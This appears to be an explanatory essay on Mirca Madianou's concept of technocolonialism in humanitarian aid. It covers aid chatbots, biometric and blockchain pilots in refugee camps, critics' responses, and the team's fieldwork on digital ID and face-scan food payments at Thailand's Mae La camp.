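WFP piloted its first chatbot on the messaging app Telegram, then moved to Facebook Messenger, which was already popular with the people it wanted to reach. One of these early chatbots came out of a 2017 hackathon in New York. WFP had no formal agreement with Facebook, so it had no control over what the company did with the data. A later version, for the Kakuma and Kalobeyei camps in Kenya, had its own website but worked only in English, and fewer than one in five households in Kalobeyei had a phone.

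Madianou tried this version ten times in 2020. On 2 December it gave 27 May as the date of the next monthly cash payment. When she asked why the two camps received different amounts, it replied that it didn't understand. Today's language models could easily interpret the question, so that part of her criticism is out of date. The wrong date is still a problem, because a better model can also give old information. A refugee could spend hours and money travelling to the wrong place, and it is unclear who would be responsible.

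Her other main example is Karim, a psychotherapy chatbot that the Silicon Valley company X2AI launched for Syrian refugees in Lebanon in 2016. It was a simpler version of Tess, which the company offered in the United States as a supplement to human therapists, but Karim was offered without them. The company tested it on about 60 people and got coverage in *The Guardian* and *The New Yorker*. Madianou doesn't report whether Karim helped or harmed the patients, so the case is clearer evidence of a double standard than of harm.

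Agencies do sometimes stop. UNHCR withdrew a chatbot it had developed with Facebook in Jordan after the pilot raised legal and data protection problems.

### Camps as laboratories

Madianou says that agencies and companies treat refugee camps as laboratories. They try out unproven products on people who can't easily refuse, and the companies gain publicity, experience and sometimes data. She connects these trials with the older use of colonies for scientific experiments.

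Some of her best evidence comes from WFP itself. An officer at its Innovation Accelerator told an audience that start-ups could get $50,000 to $100,000 to test an idea "in a developing world context". WFP's Building Blocks scheme in Jordan let Syrian refugees pay for groceries by looking into an iris scanner, and recorded the payments on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose entries nobody can delete. WFP's head of innovation, Robert Opp, admitted that a simple spreadsheet could have done the job and called the scheme a beginning. Madianou therefore asks whether it was a huge experiment. That description fits Building Blocks and Karim better than UNHCR's registration system, which by 2018 was routine and covered more than 7 million people.

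### Mundane resistance

The Rohingya strike was open protest, which is dangerous for people who depend on aid. In *Contesting Technocolonialism?*, Madianou (2022) turned to quieter, everyday resistance to digital aid. The book has a chapter on what she calls "mundane resistance". In a review, York (2026) lists its forms as strategic noncompliance, workarounds and subtle failures to fit in with digital systems.

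Researchers on the Haiyan project had already recorded something similar. Aid agencies set up a radio service with a text line for feedback, and listeners mostly used it to request songs and send greetings to friends and family. In 2015 Madianou and colleagues saw this as a way for people to regain some control over their social lives after the disaster, but added that it did nothing to redistribute resources.

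## How has the argument fared with critics and in later fieldwork?

Reviewers have mostly admired *Technocolonialism*. The publisher's description lists two 2026 prizes from the International Communication Association, the Outstanding Book Award and a prize from its Philosophy, Theory and Critique division. Mesa Vélez (2025), in *Beyond Digital Solutionism*, praised Madianou for looking past biased algorithms and data privacy to the systems that tie agencies, companies and governments together. The reviewers largely accepted her account of the harm but had doubts about what should follow from it.

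Madianou responded to the reviews in a 2026 essay, *After technocolonialism*, which discusses the idea's relevance beyond humanitarian aid, the role of capitalism, the relationship between resistance and activism, and alternative futures. The title refers to a future without technocolonialism, which she thinks people urgently need to imagine and bring about.

### Resistance and alternatives

The chapter on mundane resistance drew the most criticism. York thought it came late in the book and was somewhat underdeveloped. She credited Madianou with showing that refugees are more than passive sources of data, but found that the analysis focused mainly on domination and left little room for alternatives such as grassroots organising. She also thought this focus was consistent with Madianou's purpose, which was to explain a system rather than catalogue dissent.

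The computer scientist Amir Payberah went further in *Technocolonialism and the Politics of Digital Humanitarianism*, comparing the book with Dan McQuillan's *Resisting AI* (2022), which calls for collective refusal and for workers' and people's councils. Refugees who withhold data or use a platform in unintended ways may change how a system operates, and these changes can add up over time, but the same people still design the system, pay for it and benefit from it. Collective refusal aims to change that, though people in a camp who refuse may lose their food. Payberah therefore asked how communities could redesign or govern these systems while keeping what is useful in them, and found little in the book on the question.

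Mesa Vélez was more satisfied. She pointed to Madianou's examples of storytelling and of people using tools of control to build solidarity, and to the book's closing call for collective political action to change both technology and humanitarianism. Her reading is compatible with Payberah's, since a call for political action gives a direction but doesn't specify what an agency should use instead of an iris scanner, or who should have the power to switch the scanner off. The women who texted for tarpaulins in Tacloban are a good example of collective pressure, but they were making a government department do its job and gained no control over the relief effort.

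The reviewers also drew different practical lessons. York thought organisations testing biometrics or AI in camps should treat the book as a mandate to end some experiments. Payberah and Mesa Vélez stressed that Madianou does not reject technology outright. An agency could follow both readings by ending trials on people who can't refuse and keeping the tools that refugees find useful.

Madianou's own research was already moving towards alternatives. *Resisting Technocolonialism*, the abstract of a talk she wrote after the book, starts from practices of resistance and proposes participatory action research, in which the people concerned help carry out the work. Her project in Thailand uses this method.

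### Beyond humanitarian aid

Mesa Vélez thought the argument also applied to international development, philanthropy and government. Payberah applied it to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where thousands of people do the small tasks that keep AI systems running. The platform has ratings and transparency tools that suggest fairness, but the workers are still independent contractors and are managed by software they can't inspect. Payberah saw the same pattern in humanitarian aid, where accountability procedures don't change who holds power.

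The comparison works well for accountability and less well for colonialism. An American who labels images for a few cents has little say over the platform, but colonial history alone can't easily explain that. Couldry and Mejias (2021) had already raised the underlying problem in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*. They praised Madianou for recognising that people in the Global South (mostly poorer and formerly colonised countries) resist these systems. But they asked whether technocolonialism includes data taken from disadvantaged people in rich countries. If it does, its special connection with the Global South becomes doubtful. If it doesn't, the concept leaves out people who are treated similarly.

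Payberah also gave more attention to philanthropy as a form of economic power. The Gates Foundation, for example, funds humanitarian programmes and helps determine which problems get priority and which technologies spread. This raises the question of whether capitalism alone explains enough.

### Is "colonial" the right word?

Couldry and Mejias have spent almost a decade developing the concept of data colonialism, which differs from Madianou's technocolonialism in who loses what, and to whom.

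| | Data colonialism | Technocolonialism |
|---|---|---|
| What people lose | Control over their lives as companies turn them into profitable data | Biometric and other data, and unpaid work testing products and giving feedback |
| Who loses it | Potentially anyone, anywhere | People affected by crises, mostly in the Global South |
| Who gains | Mainly corporations, with the West and China as the two centres | Aid agencies, donors, states and companies |
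| Link with the colonial past | A new phase of colonialism, comparable to the original seizure of land | Old colonial relations that never ended and now take a digital form |

Madianou's claim is narrower than the theory of data colonialism and easier to check. In a particular camp, a researcher can find out who designed a system, who paid for it and who had to use it. Data colonialism is a theory of the whole economy, so a single case can do little to confirm or refute it.

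Both concepts rely on the word "extraction". Bot Populi reports that Katja Lindskov Jacobsen questioned the word at a seminar on Madianou's book. She said that taking gold from a village makes it poorer but doesn't create new insecurity. Biometric data can put people in new danger because it identifies them by their bodies wherever the records go. Some Rohingya feared this danger when they worried that Myanmar would get their registration data.

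Other critics object to the term "colonialism". Couldry and Mejias discuss Segura and Waisbord's argument that "data extractivism" would be more accurate, because data collection lacks the brutal physical violence of colonial rule. Couldry and Mejias reply that colonial powers also ruled through law and supposedly scientific classification. Madianou has less need of this reply, because the authorities in Bangladesh did use violence against the Rohingya strikers. But Bangladesh is itself a formerly colonised state, which complicates a simple division between Western colonisers and their victims.

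In The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*, the historian Quinn Slobodian argues that empires usually ruled through local intermediaries, and that they traded as well as plundered. His main targets are Couldry and Mejias and the recent books that describe technology companies as empires. He says that people under colonial rule could hardly overlook their subordination, whereas most people don't notice companies harvesting their data. Users also get real pleasure from their devices, and more than half of Americans have a stake in the big technology companies through shares, pensions and other funds. Slobodian concedes that "empire" may help to mobilise people, but thinks it adds little to the analysis.

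Most of this criticism weakens the data colonialism argument more than Madianou's. A refugee who must scan her face to buy rice knows she is dependent and probably has no pension fund invested in Amazon. But Slobodian's point about exchange does apply to humanitarian aid. Refugees receive food and medical care through these systems, and an account of technocolonialism has to include what they receive as well as what agencies and companies take.

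Couldry and Mejias (2026) replied to Slobodian on 1 December in *AI's Colonial Reckoning*. They agree that capitalism still orders the world. They define colonialism as a drive to seize assets across the globe for an elite, together with a way of thinking that justifies it. Their example is the training of language models on almost everything that writers and artists produce. This definition would count a successful novelist in New York as colonised, whereas Madianou's would not.

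In *Uneven development*, a commentary on other work about data and colonial history, Orit Halpern recommends the stricter approach of tracing particular colonial histories and archives and avoiding broad analogies between empires and platforms. Biometrics is Madianou's best case by this standard. Bot Populi compares UNHCR's use of iris scans on Afghan refugees with early trials of fingerprinting to prevent pension fraud. The purposes were alike, but that doesn't prove one practice led to the other, since governments check for fraud in many places without a colonial past.

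The language of colonialism came from activists as well as universities. Nothias (2025), in *An intellectual history of digital colonialism*, found that digital rights activists from the Global South had spent the past decade developing and popularising it. Their use of the word is a reason to take it seriously, but it doesn't show whether the word fits a particular system.

### A digital ID pilot in a camp hospital

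In Thailand, Madianou set out to learn what refugees thought of biometrics. She had learned little about this from her earlier interviews. She worked with Charlotte Hill of Chiang Mai University, who had worked with displaced people on the Myanmar border for more than ten years, and Hayso Thako, a researcher at the same university who serves on the Karen Refugee Committee. The Karen are an ethnic group from Myanmar, and many live in the Thai camps.

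Over 18 months of ethnography, the team spoke with 174 refugees and 27 experts involved in the aid operation. They held individual and group interviews, observed daily life and ran art sessions. A resulting paper on a digital ID system in a camp hospital was one of three winners of the 2026 Decolonising the Digital Award from the International Association for Media and Communication Research (IAMCR). The award committee praised the paper's clarity and its critique of "colonial logics". IAMCR's *Decolonising the Digital Award Winners 2026* (2026) includes the team's summary.

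That summary names neither the camp nor the sponsors. But Madianou and Hill's *Digital Identity, Datafication and Epidermalisation in a Refugee Camp* (2025), which comes from the same fieldwork, describes Mae La, Thailand's largest refugee camp, with over 37,700 people. It mentions that the International Rescue Committee (IRC), an aid organisation, and ID2020, a private consortium, piloted biometrics for medical care there in 2018. This is almost certainly the system in the award-winning paper.

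The non-profit iRespond supplied the technology. Its software turns an iris scan into a unique number, which a clinic can use to find a returning patient's file. Scott Reid, iRespond's chief operating officer, said in an interview with Sovrin (2018), whose blockchain the project had chosen, that the IDs would give residents access to healthcare and the IRC accurate medical records. The same system might later record residents' education and skills.

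The sponsors also promised "self-sovereign identity", meaning records that people control themselves. A patient who moves away should be able to show her records to a new doctor herself, rather than depend on the hospital to release her file, as she would with an ordinary hospital database. ID2020's entry in the Paris Peace Forum's *Digital health ID* (2020) said participants would have greater control over their information, and warned that people without portable records would face greater threats, including exploitation, if the camp closed.

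Madianou, Hill and Thako found that nobody had told the local communities about this promise and that the sponsors never fulfilled it, even when a need for portable data arose. The project therefore delivered a patient register with iris scanning, but without the promised control. This is their most damaging finding about the technology because it shows that the project fell short of its sponsors' own aims.

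### An experiment nobody announced

The organisers replaced the existing patient registration with the new system despite local misgivings, and did not announce it as a pilot. Madianou and her colleagues call this "surreptitious experimentation", or testing a technology on people without telling them it is a test.

Madianou had already used the term in her book. In *Surreptitious experimentation*, Madianou (2024) explains it through WFP's Building Blocks scheme, which began as a pilot with 10,000 people, grew to 106,000 refugees in Jordan, and by 2021 had over a million users there and in Bangladesh. During the pilot, the scheme was the only way to receive the aid. Madianou argues that an experiment becomes hard to see when it is part of a service people need every day. They take the service for granted, and the testing can continue without a clear end. At Mae La, a patient registering at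 the hospital would have had no particular reason to suspect a trial.

ID2020 announced the Mae La pilot at its annual summit, and the OECD's *ID2020 Alliance* quotes the consortium's plan to "test a variety of digital identity interventions" and collect evidence on their effects. The pilot was "surreptitious" in the sense that the refugees did not know Mae La was a test site, although the industry could easily find out. Madianou's argument doesn't require anyone to have deceived the refugees on purpose, and the team's summary does not allege that anyone did.

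One problem with consent is the lack of information. A patient who thinks a system is finished can't weigh the risks of an unfinished one. As someone in the aid sector told Madianou, "the problem begins when not all people understand that they participate in an experiment". The other problem is that people can't really refuse, as with UNHCR's biometric registration. A signed form solves neither problem, and Madianou thinks it can make a bad practice look legitimate.

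The evidence on consent is good. The team could compare what refugees understood with what the sponsors had published, and they interviewed people who worked in the aid operation. Some patients may have forgotten an explanation from years before, but forgetting wouldn't explain the lack of any alternative. Most of the refugees said no one had explained the camp's biometric systems to them. Some worried that the face scanners could harm them and had no chance to ask.

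The team also concluded that the pilot caused harm and deepened existing inequalities in medical aid. Interviews can show how this happened to particular people, but not how common it was among the camp's residents. The team also didn't measure whether the old registration mixed up more patients or made them wait longer. iRespond says its scans save time and match returning patients accurately, and that could be true at Mae La even if nobody there gave meaningful consent. *Identity at the Margins*, a similar qualitative study by Shoemaker, Baslan and colleagues, covered 198 refugees in Lebanon, Jordan and Uganda. Madianou's team spoke to almost as many in one place, so they could learn far more about that camp but less about whether other camps are like it.

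Their claim that the pilot revived the colonial logics of aid is harder to establish, because no European power colonised Thailand. The colonial connection has to come from elsewhere, such as Britain's past rule of Myanmar, where the refugees came from, or the history of Western aid. The finding on consent doesn't depend on that connection, because testing an unfinished system on uninformed patients would be wrong in a London hospital too.

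### Buying food with a face scan

For food aid, Madianou and Hill do compare a digital system with the paper one it replaced. Refugees at Mae La used to collect five standard items with a ration book on a fixed day. They queued for hours and carried home a month's rice, about 25 kg for an average family, often over several kilometres. In 2019 the Border Consortium, the main organisation responsible for the camp, introduced a "food card" with a magnetic strip and a password. It switched to face recognition in 2023 because of concerns about fraud and the need for contactless payment during the pandemic.

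Refugees can now shop whenever they like and buy small amounts. The shops stock 29 items, but people said the allowance covered only rice and cooking oil, and many preferred the certainty of fixed rations. This complaint is about receiving an allowance instead of food, since rising prices would have reduced the value of a paper voucher just as much.

When Naw Min buys groceries, the shopkeeper scans her face with a phone, and the payment goes through if face recognition finds at least 70% similarity with her stored picture. The scan often fails, and she has to call her husband to come and scan his face instead. Later she goes back to the aid office for a new picture. "There must be something wrong with my face," she told the researchers. Others described their faces as "not valid". Madianou and Hill connect these remarks with Frantz Fanon's account of how people internalise a sense of racial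 inferiority. The remarks clearly show humiliation, but establishing that race caused the failures would require comparing error rates between groups, or at least ruling out poor cameras and old photographs.

The refugees also found ways around the system. The software accepts or rejects each person separately, but people in the camp share what they have, so a family whose scan fails can still eat. York wanted Madianou to examine this sort of everyday adaptation more fully.

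### What refugees would want instead

Both papers belong to a wider project that Madianou and Hill lead with British Academy funding. According to the British Academy's *Reimagining digital identity*, the project aims to understand responsible digital identity from Karen refugees' point of view and to influence policy. The researchers asked refugees to imagine and draw an ideal identification system. Goldsmiths' *Reimagining Digital Identity* (2025) exhibited these drawings in London from 1 November to 1 December 2025, and there have been four international exhibitions in all.

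The people who have to use the systems are proposing alternatives, which partly answers the reviewers who wanted them. Payberah's question about power is still open, because aid organisations and their funders decide what the camp gets.

Madianou and Hill also argue that no card or scan can replace a legal identity. The UN has set a goal of legal identity for all, and supporters of digital ID often present their systems as a way to reach it. Refugees without papers sometimes use their enrolment in a food programme as evidence of their status, but enrolment doesn't make them citizens. Bot Populi had criticised the book for saying too little about non-citizenship, which makes a refugee's position different from that of a typhoon survivor in her own country. Better software would not give citizenship to refugees at Mae La, where some people have lived for more than 30 years.
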